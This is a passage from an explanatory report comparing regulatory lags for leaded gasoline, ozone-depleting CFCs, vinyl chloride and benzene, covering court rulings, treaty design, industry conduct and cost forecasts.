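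The rule protecting catalytic converters did not require a finding that lead harmed anyone. Engineers could show that lead damaged converters far more easily than doctors could show how it affected children. As people scrapped their older cars, leaded gasoline would gradually have lost its market.

### The health rule and *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The EPA also wanted a rule based on health, because older cars would go on emitting lead for years and someone might invent a catalytic converter that tolerated it. A finding on health would also help countries that did not require converters. The agency gave much of the work to two new employees, Bridbord and Hanson, who later described it in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009).

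The first proposal, in February 1972, aimed to keep lead in the air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre. It relied on studies that linked lead in air to lead in blood without separating the effects of air, food, paint and dust. The agency gave up the air target and argued instead that gasoline added to the total lead people absorbed, especially children who swallowed roadside dust. Industry representatives said that as many as 50 refineries might close. Bridbord and Hanson report that only one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the lead rules.

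The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked a court to intervene, and the court ordered the EPA to decide by late November 1973 whether to limit lead in gasoline. The final rule cut the average lead content from about 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 over five years.

Ethyl and others sued, and in December 1974 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule, two to one. The panel wanted factual proof that lead from cars measurably increased the lead in people's bodies and that this increase caused a significant health hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). That was close to impossible to show, because lead from food, paint and exhaust mixes in the blood.

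In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control an additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The majority reasoned that a danger is a threat of harm, and that a town can be in danger from a hurricane that never strikes it. It also reasoned that a small chance of harm can justify a rule if the harm would be grave enough. The EPA had found a "significant risk" and did not have to prove that anyone was already ill. It could also consider lead from exhaust together with lead from other sources.

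The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the law. Another section of the same Act required an actual "adverse effect", and the majority read that section as demanding proof of harm. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, the court would have set the rule aside again. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1976.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

The best-known evidence of harm to children at everyday exposures came three years after the ruling. Teeth store lead, whereas blood mostly shows recent exposure, so Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth from schoolchildren, more than 2,000 by Needleman's later account and 2,500 by Kovarik's. They compared the lead in the teeth with the children's intelligence and behaviour, allowing for social class and other differences. Children with more lead did worse, losing about five IQ points.

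On the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point drop across a whole population raises the share scoring below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and lowers the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%. The industry called this loss small, which it might be for one child.

In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data. Kovarik reports that EPA science advisers eventually dismissed the charge. A second complaint led to a 1991 National Institutes of Health inquiry, which a law firm representing Ethyl had suggested. Kovarik says Needleman's methods and conclusions were vindicated again. Kovarik sympathises with Needleman, so later research is better support for Needleman's conclusions. A combined analysis of seven long-term studies found a loss of about six IQ points as blood lead rose from below 1 to 10 µg/dL, which is a small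 fraction of Kehoe's threshold.

The EPA issued its health rule in 1973, six years before Needleman's 1979 paper, so measuring the lag from that paper gives minus six years.

### What happened to blood lead

Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American gasoline fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Children's average fell from 13.7 µg/dL in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of food-can solder and house paint, so gasoline does not explain the whole decline. But a decline this steep is hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that lead in the air contributed almost nothing. A 1983 European study that used isotopes to trace gasoline lead in northern Italy also found it to be a substantial source of human exposure.

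By January 1986 the EPA had cut the limit to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon. Leaded fuel accounted for only about 0.6% of gasoline sales when the ban on its use in road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Most of the lead had gone a decade before the ban, although the ban provides a clear end date.

### The lags outside the United States

A British government committee cleared leaded petrol in 1930 after taking advice from Kehoe and Cumming, so the American reassurances delayed action in Europe too. Germany was the first European country to limit lead, in 1972. The Oxford Lead Symposium names Japan as the first country anywhere to regulate it, so Japan's first rule would date from 1972 or earlier.

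The European Community did not require filling stations to offer unleaded petrol until Britain and Germany both wanted lead removed, for different reasons. In 1983 Britain wanted to protect children. Germany soon joined it because dying forests had persuaded the country to adopt catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol. The Community agreed the requirement in a 1985 directive, and most leaded petrol became illegal in the European Union in 2000.

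Poorer countries took longer to phase out leaded gasoline, and suppliers had reason to keep those markets open. In 2010 two former executives of Octel, a British manufacturer of the lead additive, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep allowing its use. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded fuel for cars, in 2021.

| End point | From the 1925 conference | From Patterson's 1965 paper |
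|---|---|---|
| Japan's first rule, 1972 at the latest | 47 years at most | 7 years at most |
| Germany's first limit, 1972 | 47 years | 7 years |
| US health-based rule, 1973 | 48 years | 8 years |
| US ban for road vehicles, 1996 | 71 years | 31 years |
| European Union ban, 2000 | 75 years | 35 years |
| End of sales in Algeria, 2021 | 96 years | 56 years |

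## Why were ozone-depleting chemicals regulated sooner?

The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) four years after two chemists first proposed that the gases would destroy ozone, and before anyone had measured any ozone loss. Spray cans were easy to give up, which explains much of that speed. Phasing out other uses took far longer, and rich countries did not stop producing CFCs for nearly all purposes until 1996.

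### The prediction of 1974

Thomas Midgley, whose team had found tetraethyl lead, also led the General Motors work that produced CFCs in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs don't burn, poison people or react with much else. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics.

In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock found a CFC in the air all the way across the Atlantic. Most of what industry had ever made still seemed to be up there. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would eventually go, and published their answer in June 1974:

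1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down and rain does not wash them out, so over decades they drift up into the stratosphere.
2. There, strong ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the molecule.
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives its own up: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom leaves step 4 unchanged and returns to step 3. It can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before other reactions remove it. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so losing ozone would expose people on the ground to more of that light.

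The warning that CFCs would destroy ozone was a prediction from laboratory chemistry. Nobody had measured a fall in ozone or identified anyone harmed by one. Waiting for either kind of evidence would have led to more damage, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years and would go on destroying ozone long after factories stopped making them.

Other scientists were ready to check the two chemists' work. Pollock's *Ozone and CFC's* shows that nitric oxide can take the place of chlorine in the same cycle, and scientists had worried since about 1970 that supersonic airliners would release nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere. The US Department of Transportation was already paying for research on this, according to Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*. In the lead case, by contrast, companies that sold the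 fuel had paid for nearly all the research for forty years.

### The aerosol ban

Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC propellants in December 1974. American shoppers began boycotting CFC aerosols the next year, and manufacturers switched to pumps, roll-ons, or cheaper propellants such as butane. Oregon passed a law against CFC aerosols in 1975, only a year after the warning.

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory in September 1976. It largely accepted the chemistry and estimated that ozone would eventually fall by about 7% if releases continued at the 1973 rate. But it advised the government to wait up to two years for better data before regulating. Federal agencies announced within weeks that they would regulate anyway. Morris quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the Food and Drug Administration, describing the choice as "negligible benefit measured against possible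 catastrophic risk". Russell Peterson, the chair of the White House's environmental council, had worked for the CFC manufacturer DuPont for 26 years. He argued that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty", the reverse of what most health officials had said about lead in 1925.

Morris dates the ban on most CFC sprays to 1976, and Pollock dates it to 1978. The agencies announced their plan in 1976, proposed rules in 1977 and issued the final rules in March 1978. Companies had to stop making most CFC sprays that December. The lag from 1974 is therefore two years to a statement of intent and four years to a binding national rule.

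Sprays accounted for around half of American CFC use, but banning CFCs in them was easy because sales were already falling and the substitutes were cheap. The ban did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, foam or solvents, where replacing CFCs would be much harder.

Canada and a few Nordic countries also banned some uses. The European Community did less. Pollock lists a voluntary limit on production in 1979. In a formal decision in March 1980, member states agreed not to add production capacity for the two main CFCs and to cut the use of these CFCs in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level. European factories had so much spare capacity that they could raise output considerably without breaking the capacity limit.

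### The stall of the early 1980s

In 1980 the EPA proposed to consider a limit on all American CFC production. The Reagan administration took office the following January and let the idea drop. Politics was only part of the reason, because the scientific case had also become weaker. The National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone from continued CFC releases:

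| Report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Chemists had measured the relevant reaction rates more accurately, and each correction changed the models' predictions. In the five years to 1984, the predicted harm fell by more than three quarters, as an opponent of regulation could fairly point out. But the predictions assumed steady releases. Production dropped after the aerosol bans, then returned to roughly its 1974 level by 1987 as demand grew for foam, solvents and cooling.

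The revisions make the lag harder to measure. Measuring it from 1974 means assuming that the evidence crossed a threshold once and stayed above it. With a strict enough threshold, the evidence could have crossed it in 1979 and fallen back below it by 1984, and it isn't obvious whether the time spent below the threshold should count toward the lag.

In 1981, the UN Environment Programme set up a group to draft a treaty, and 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed them to share research but did not limit any chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the European Community had wanted a worldwide limit on production capacity. Each side was proposing a rule it already had at home. The countries agreed to try again for a binding protocol by 1987.

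### What did the negotiators know about the ozone hole?

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna signing, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling much lower every southern spring than it used to. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the amount of ozone overhead, to about 200 by 1984.

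The survey had measured ozone since the 1950s out of general scientific interest, not to look for damage from CFCs, and the European Environment Agency calls the discovery "essentially serendipitous". A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had reported very low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors.

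No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. The models covered reactions between gases and predicted a slow, worldwide thinning of a few percent. Over Antarctica, as Pollock explains, a ring of winter winds traps air cold enough for ice clouds to form. Most of the chlorine in that air is held in two fairly harmless compounds, but reactions on the surface of the ice release it, and the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly when sunlight returns in spring. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical, but the models built on their work did not predict where the worst damage would occur or how fast.

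Did the hole cause the treaty? The European Environment Agency wrote in 2003 that the discovery "triggered" the international measures. The order of events makes this hard to accept as it stands:

- **June 1974:** Molina and Rowland publish their prediction.
- **March 1985:** Countries sign the Vienna Convention and plan a protocol.
- **May 1985:** Farman and colleagues report the hole.
- **August to November 1986:** A team at McMurdo Station in Antarctica investigates its cause.
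- **16 September 1987:** About two dozen countries and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol.
- **30 September 1987:** NASA releases the first results from aircraft flown into the hole.
- **March 1988:** An international panel reports that ozone has also fallen over the northern hemisphere.

When the negotiators signed, the best evidence on the cause of the ozone hole came from the McMurdo team, which had concluded that chemistry involving man-made gases "probably plays an important role". Morris stresses the "probably". Other scientists still thought that changes in air movement or solar activity could explain the hole. Measurements from aircraft settled most of the argument by showing that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. The flights began in August, but one of those that showed the pattern most clearly took place on the day of the signing. Pollock's entry for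 1987 lists the flights before the signing, but that order doesn't show that the delegates had the results.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the talks relied on models of global ozone and set the ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. He had an interest in presenting the treaty as an act of foresight, though the dates support him on the science. The hole probably still mattered, because it alarmed the public and showed that the models could miss something very large. It may have made governments willing to accept deeper cuts. But they had already planned a protocol for 1987 before they heard of the hole, so the treaty rested mainly on prediction.

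Farman (1990) wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the end of the problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

### Why did DuPont change sides?

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health through ozone loss, but it then opposed further rules for a decade. In September 1986 the American industry's lobby group accepted a limit on the growth of worldwide CFC production, and DuPont endorsed international limits later that month. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

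One explanation is that the science persuaded DuPont. A large international assessment in 1986 had found CFCs building up quickly in the atmosphere and projected substantial ozone loss if production kept growing. The company employed atmospheric scientists who could follow this work.

A second explanation is that DuPont needed regulation to create a market for CFC substitutes. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s and cut the work back around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that replacements could be ready in about five years but would cost several times as much as CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs stayed cheap and legal.

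The third explanation is commercial advantage. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont backed controls because it stood to profit from replacing a cheap commodity with newer, more expensive chemicals. Some European officials suspected this at the time. American companies also had a defensive reason to support a treaty, which would bind their European competitors as well as them. They already faced the possibility of domestic rules, because the Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA for failing to act on CFCs, and the settlement required the agency to decide on such rules by late 1987.

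The commercial accounts explain DuPont's position in 1986 better than the scientific one does. DuPont asked only for limits, when it faced American rules that its foreign rivals would escape. The commercial accounts explain its 1988 decision much less well. On 4 March that year, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the international panel reported the northern ozone losses, and on 24 March DuPont announced its phase-out. Its substitutes and competitors changed little in those 20 days. However, Morris dates the first corporate phase-out pledges to January 1988 and credits the Protocol, which suggests that the treaty had already made the decision easier. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford to keep its 1975 promise.

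### A treaty designed to be tightened

The Protocol that countries signed in 1987 was too weak to solve the problem. It covered five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from 1989 and halve it by the end of the 1990s. The United States had wanted eventual cuts of 95% and the European Community had first offered a freeze, so 50% was a compromise. EPA analysts calculated that it would take a cut of about 85% just to stop CFCs from accumulating.

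Provisions for changing the treaty rescued it. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists had to report at least every four years, and governments had to review the controls in light of the reports. Governments could then vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list, provided that majority also accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Such an *adjustment* bound every member, including those that had voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments. Adding a new chemical still required a formal amendment.

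Governments used this power almost immediately. Farman records that ministers meeting in Brussels in March 1989 accepted the need for a complete phase-out. The members set a deadline of 2000 at their London meeting in 1990, and in Copenhagen two years later they brought it forward to the start of 1996. Governments took 13 years from the warning to agree on a 50% cut, and five more to agree on a cut of almost 100% by an earlier date.

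The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join. Members could not import the listed chemicals from non-members, and later could not export to them either, so a country that stayed out would lose access to most of the market. That threat would have been weaker if several large producers had stayed out together.

Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply, but China and India refused to join on those terms. They had barely begun to use CFCs and would be paying for a problem that richer countries had created. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover the added cost of switching, and both countries joined within about two years. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on a 2027 to 2029 budget of US$695 million for the fund, including $335 million left over from earlier periods.

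### The lags by start date and end point

The table subtracts calendar years. A minus sign means that the rule came before the evidence.

| End point | From the 1974 prediction | From the discovery of the hole, 1985 | From the panel on northern losses, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | 4 years | −7 years | −10 years |
| Montreal Protocol signed, 1987 | 13 years | 2 years | −1 year |
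| Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | 15 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| CFC phase-out in rich countries, 1996 | 22 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| CFC phase-out in poorer countries, 2010 | 36 years | 25 years | 22 years |

The 4-year figure is the most likely to mislead because it covers only one use in one country. Mégie (2006) presents the same history as a delay, since the issue emerged in the early 1970s but international rules did not come until the mid-1980s. The response can reasonably be called quick or slow. Thirteen years is short compared with the 48 between the leaded gasoline conference and the first American health rule, but world production of CFCs was about as high at the end of those 13 years as at the start.

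### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Members had phased out 99.5% of the chemicals under the Protocol's ozone controls by November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere is responding much more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. It also cites the UN's 2022 assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The UN has published the executive summary of its 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

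The ozone hole's size in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and still expects recovery later this century. It estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

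The models that Morris cites project that, without any controls, ozone loss would be severe worldwide by the middle of this century. No one can check this projection directly, but it is based on chemistry that scientists have since confirmed in the atmosphere.

However, scientists now expect recovery to come later than they once did. In 2006, the UN's scientists expected chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to return to their pre-1980 level by 2049, but by 2022 they expected this in 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Part of the change comes from better modelling, and part from leaks from old equipment and other unexpected emissions.

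Some of the leaks are legal because the Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, assuming that very little escapes. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery*, Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% of production escapes, compared with 0.5% in their reference case, and find that production for this purpose is growing. If losses continue at that rate, they could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. At their November 2026 meeting, the Protocol's members discussed adding stations to monitor controlled chemicals in regions that have few, but could not agree on how to run them.

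## Why did vinyl chloride get a rule in months and benzene in decades?

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened in 1971 and issued rules on both vinyl chloride and benzene in its first decade, under the same statute. It issued its final vinyl chloride rule less than nine months after a company reported that workers had died of a rare cancer. OSHA was not much slower with benzene, issuing a rule about ten months after it received the first study of exposed workers, but the courts threw that rule out. American workers did not get a lasting limit based on benzene's cancer risk until 1987, although doctors had known since 1897 that benzene could destroy bone marrow.

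### The vinyl chloride rule of 1974

Vinyl chloride is a gas that factories turn into the plastic PVC. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that men from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer with only about 25 cases a year in the United States. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974) describes four cases in one section of the plant, which employed about 270 people. John Creech, the plant's doctor, had connected the cases.

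- **22 January 1974:** Goodrich informs the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), OSHA's research arm.
- **15 February:** OSHA holds a hearing, at which the Italian scientist Cesare Maltoni describes the same cancer in rats.
- **5 April:** OSHA issues an emergency limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) of air, down from 500.
- **15 April:** A laboratory working for the industry tells officials that 2 of 200 mice developed the cancer at 50 ppm.
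- **10 May:** OSHA proposes to allow no detectable vinyl chloride.
- **4 October:** OSHA publishes the final rule, a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours.
- **1 April 1975:** The rule takes effect.

The law explains some of this speed. OSHA could impose an emergency limit without the usual hearings, but then had six months to issue a permanent one. It met that deadline with a day to spare. OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) gives the deadline as the reason for holding the main hearing so soon.

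No one had evidence that vinyl chloride caused cancer below 50 ppm, but OSHA reasoned that no one could identify a safe dose either. It set the limit at the lowest level it thought factories could eventually reach. "We cannot wait until indisputable answers to these questions are available," it wrote. The manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court rejected their case in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*. Clark (1975), a retired Supreme Court justice sitting on that court, held that OSHA had a duty to protect workers even where the research was deficient.

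### What the companies knew before 1974

The industry had much earlier warnings. Dow Chemical published a study in 1961 showing liver damage in animals, and its scientists recommended a limit of 50 ppm. Other manufacturers kept to 500 ppm. OSHA adopted the 500 ppm limit in 1971 as part of a list of limits from 1968.

The first evidence that vinyl chloride could cause cancer came in 1970, when P. L. Viola, an Italian doctor, reported tumours in rats. His results were public, but the rats had breathed 30,000 ppm, 60 times the workplace limit, and he warned against drawing conclusions about people. Maltoni then found liver and kidney cancers at 250 ppm, half the limit. European companies that were helping to fund his work told American companies about his findings in Washington on 14 November 1972, under a secrecy agreement. In *Vinyl chloride*, Soffritti, Sass and colleagues report that an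 official of the British company ICI would not discuss the results until the tables had been cleared of notepaper.

In January 1973 NIOSH formally asked for all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. A confidential Dow memo from that March, since published by PBS, cited a need for data "to refute, or to explain the European data". Industry representatives met NIOSH on 17 July. Clark wrote that they revealed the 250 ppm result that day, while Soffritti and colleagues say they mentioned only Viola's experiment. The CDC report of February 1974, to which NIOSH contributed, supports the second version. It still described the Italian experiments as using far higher concentrations than workers were likely to meet, which was true of Viola's experiment but not of Maltoni's.

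| Start date | Lag to the final rule of October 1974 |
|---|---|
| Dow's study of liver damage, 1961 | 13 years |
| Viola's first report, March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Companies share Maltoni's results, November 1972 | 1 year 11 months |
| Maltoni speaks at a conference in Bologna, April 1973 | 1 year 6 months |
| Goodrich's report, January 1974 | 8 months |

The lag from 1961 concerns liver damage, not cancer, and OSHA did not exist for most of those years. The lag from November 1972 is the hardest to attribute. It should count because there was already evidence about doses that workers actually breathed, but the companies kept quiet for most of that time. Maltoni's Bologna talk made the results public, although regulators seem to have missed it.

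Another agency, the Food and Drug Administration, acted before Goodrich's report. In May 1973 it suspended its approval of PVC bottles for alcoholic drinks, citing a law that banned any food additive shown to cause cancer in animals or people. That law did not require anyone to work out the risk to people who drank from the bottles.

### Benzene before 1977

Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol. In 1897 the researcher Santessen reported bone marrow failure in young women making bicycle tyres in Sweden. A 1926 survey of 12 American plants found abnormally low white blood cell counts in 32% of workers, and in 1928 two French doctors published the first case of leukaemia linked to benzene. By 1939, according to Infante's *Benzene*, several investigators were urging factories to use other solvents.

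Doctors had linked two poisonings that year to benzene levels of 25 ppm or less. Even so, in 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a voluntary body, recommended a limit of 100 ppm. It had lowered the limit to 25 ppm by 1957. These were only recommendations, though Massachusetts had imposed a limit of 35 ppm by 1948. The evidence was scattered across decades of case reports from several countries, and the European Environment Agency notes that nobody collated it.

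Benzene had a national limit well before 1987, because OSHA adopted an existing industry-wide standard of 10 ppm in 1971. Officials considered 10 ppm low enough to prevent the blood diseases, but that did not establish that it would prevent leukaemia. NIOSH called a link between benzene and leukaemia a "distinct possibility" in 1974 and "conclusive" in August 1976, but it still had no good data on what dose was dangerous.

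Peter Infante and his colleagues at NIOSH then studied two Ohio plants that made Pliofilm, a rubberised food wrap. They followed 748 workers, exposed to benzene in the 1940s, until 1975. *Leukaemia in Benzene Workers* reported that seven had died of leukaemia, five times the 1.4 expected, with a tenfold excess of two types combined. Industry consultants replied that the deaths were a random cluster, though the researchers calculated that chance would produce such an excess at most about once in 500 times.

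### The Benzene decision of 1980

NIOSH sent OSHA an interim report on the Pliofilm workers in April 1977. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, due to take effect on 21 May, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court blocked it two days beforehand. OSHA issued a permanent rule on 10 February 1978. The Fifth Circuit struck that down too, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its judgment in July 1980.

The study's exposure estimates were its weak point. The interim report had put exposures at the two plants at roughly 0 to 15 ppm, partly because a 1946 inspection had rated one of them "safe", which at the time meant anything up to 100 ppm. Five of the seven dead had worked at the other plant, where a 1948 survey found well over 100 ppm, and up to 1,000 ppm in places. The study was good evidence that benzene caused leukaemia, but weak evidence about the risk at 10 ppm, the limit OSHA wanted to lower.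 A Dow study found three leukaemia deaths, against 0.2 expected, among workers exposed to less than 10 ppm, but all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals.

As with vinyl chloride, OSHA argued that benzene causes cancer, that no one had proved any dose safe, and that the limit should therefore be as low as feasible. NIOSH had even carried over the 1 ppm figure from vinyl chloride, where it was about the lowest concentration simple instruments could detect.

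Justice Stevens, writing the lead opinion, rejected this. The statute allowed rules that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and he reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a *significant risk*. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling put "the burden of medical uncertainty" on workers.

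The ruling raised the evidence threshold and narrowed the claim the evidence had to support. Showing that benzene causes leukaemia was no longer enough, because OSHA had to show a significant risk at 10 ppm. If the lag were measured from the first evidence to pass that test, it would start in the 1980s and last a few years at most.

OSHA spent much of the next seven years estimating that risk, while experts argued over how much benzene people had breathed in the 1940s, which no one could go back and measure. Unions took the agency to court, and in 1986 the D.C. Circuit's *In re United Steelworkers of America* described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed. The 1987 rule set the limit at 1 ppm, the same as ten years earlier. OSHA estimated that even this limit would allow 10 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime.

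Infante and a colleague estimated that the ten-year delay would eventually cause 275 deaths from leukaemia and another blood cancer. An industry witness had earlier calculated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, a rate about 80 times lower. Infante had spent years arguing for the rule, and the witness was defending companies that opposed it. Infante's figure is better supported because it uses OSHA's full risk assessment, but it depends on the same disputed exposure levels.

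| Start date | To the 10 ppm limit, 1971 | To the 1978 rule, later struck down | To the 1987 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood disease, 1897 | 74 years | 81 years | 90 years |
| First leukaemia case, 1928 | 43 years | 50 years | 59 years |
| NIOSH calls the leukaemia link conclusive, 1976 | −5 years | 2 years | 11 years |
| Pliofilm study, 1977 | −6 years | 1 year | 10 years |

### How the two hazards differed

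| | Vinyl chloride | Benzene |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that prompted the rule | 7 liver cancers at one plant | 7 leukaemia deaths at two plants |
| Excess over the expected number | At least 400-fold | Fivefold |
| Where exposure was heaviest | 37 PVC plants owned by 21 companies, plus a few making the gas | Rubber factories, refineries, coke ovens, laboratories and many small firms |
| Workers | About 6,500 in those plants | 629,000 covered by the 1978 rule, of whom 35,000 would have breathed less benzene |
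| Limit in force beforehand | 500 ppm | 10 ppm |
| Lowest dose with good evidence of cancer | 50 ppm, in mice | Probably over 100 ppm, in workers |

Falk, Creech and colleagues reported the seven liver cancers in *Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant*. Heath, Falk and Creech (1975) found 13 cases at four plants and reported the 400-fold excess in *Characteristics of cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among vinyl chloride workers*. This cancer is so rare that seven cases convinced even the manufacturers, whereas people could still argue that seven leukaemia deaths were due to chance. Charlie Clutterbuck, a British scientist who advised unions at the time, wrote in a panel in Soffritti and colleagues' chapter that if vinyl chloride had caused lung cancer instead, "we may not know even today."

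But the disease's rarity did not guarantee quick recognition. Heath and colleagues traced the first American case to 1961, and the average patient had started working with vinyl chloride 20 years before diagnosis. Doctors had diagnosed two of the first four Louisville men with cirrhosis and found their cancer only at autopsy.

The previous limits probably mattered as much in court. The limit for vinyl chloride was ten times the dose that gave mice cancer, so OSHA could easily justify a large cut. The limit for benzene was already well below the doses in the Pliofilm plants. But OSHA used much the same reasoning for its last vinyl chloride cut, from 50 ppm to 1, as for its benzene cut from 10 ppm to 1.

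### Predicted and actual costs

Vinyl chloride looked more expensive to control than benzene. Soffritti and colleagues report an industry forecast of up to $90 billion and 2 million lost jobs, and a 1997 note to the CDC report cites an industry-sponsored study that put the cost at $25 billion. An analysis in 2000 put the actual cost at $278 million. By these figures, the forecasts were about 90 to 320 times too high.

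Comparing the $90 billion with the $278 million is not quite fair. The warning about 2 million jobs assumed that the industry would collapse, so the $90 billion may be the cost of losing the industry rather than the cost of controlling the gas. OSHA's own consultant expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound at the strictest level, or about $276 million a year on output of 5.2 billion pounds. That forecast was about right if the $278 million was a yearly cost, but several times too high if it was a one-off cost.

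The consultant was clearly wrong to doubt that PVC plants could get average exposure below 10 to 15 ppm. Goodrich had already cut the average at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 by the summer of 1974. Manufacturers then used steam to strip 99% of the leftover gas from the plastic, and one company patented a closed process and licensed it to others at a profit.

High predicted costs cannot explain why benzene's rule failed, since vinyl chloride's rule survived much worse forecasts. OSHA predicted that benzene's would require $266 million in equipment, about $200 million in first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that. The cost per worker protected ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in the refineries that made benzene. Stevens called the rule "an expensive way" to give a fairly small number of employees extra protection. Infante reports that most American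 workplaces later kept exposure to 0.2 to 0.3 ppm or less, so the limit was achievable.

### How far can two cases go?

Comparing two hazards under the same agency and statute rules out some simple explanations. OSHA was able to regulate a carcinogen within a year, and did so twice. But the comparison can't show how much each difference between the cases contributed, because the disease, the number of workplaces, the previous limit and the court all differed at once. No one knows whether the vinyl chloride rule would have passed the significant-risk test, or whether the benzene rule would have survived before Clark's court in 1975. The cases also influenced each other, as the borrowed figure of 1 ppm shows.

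Britain's experience suggests that a rare cancer and a small number of plants were not enough to produce a limit of 1 ppm. Britain had the same evidence on vinyl chloride and only about a dozen plants, and its industry spent £9 million on improvements within a year. But a committee of unions, employers and government settled on a code of practice that recommended working to 25 ppm and had less legal force than the American rule.

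## Which factors shortened the lags?

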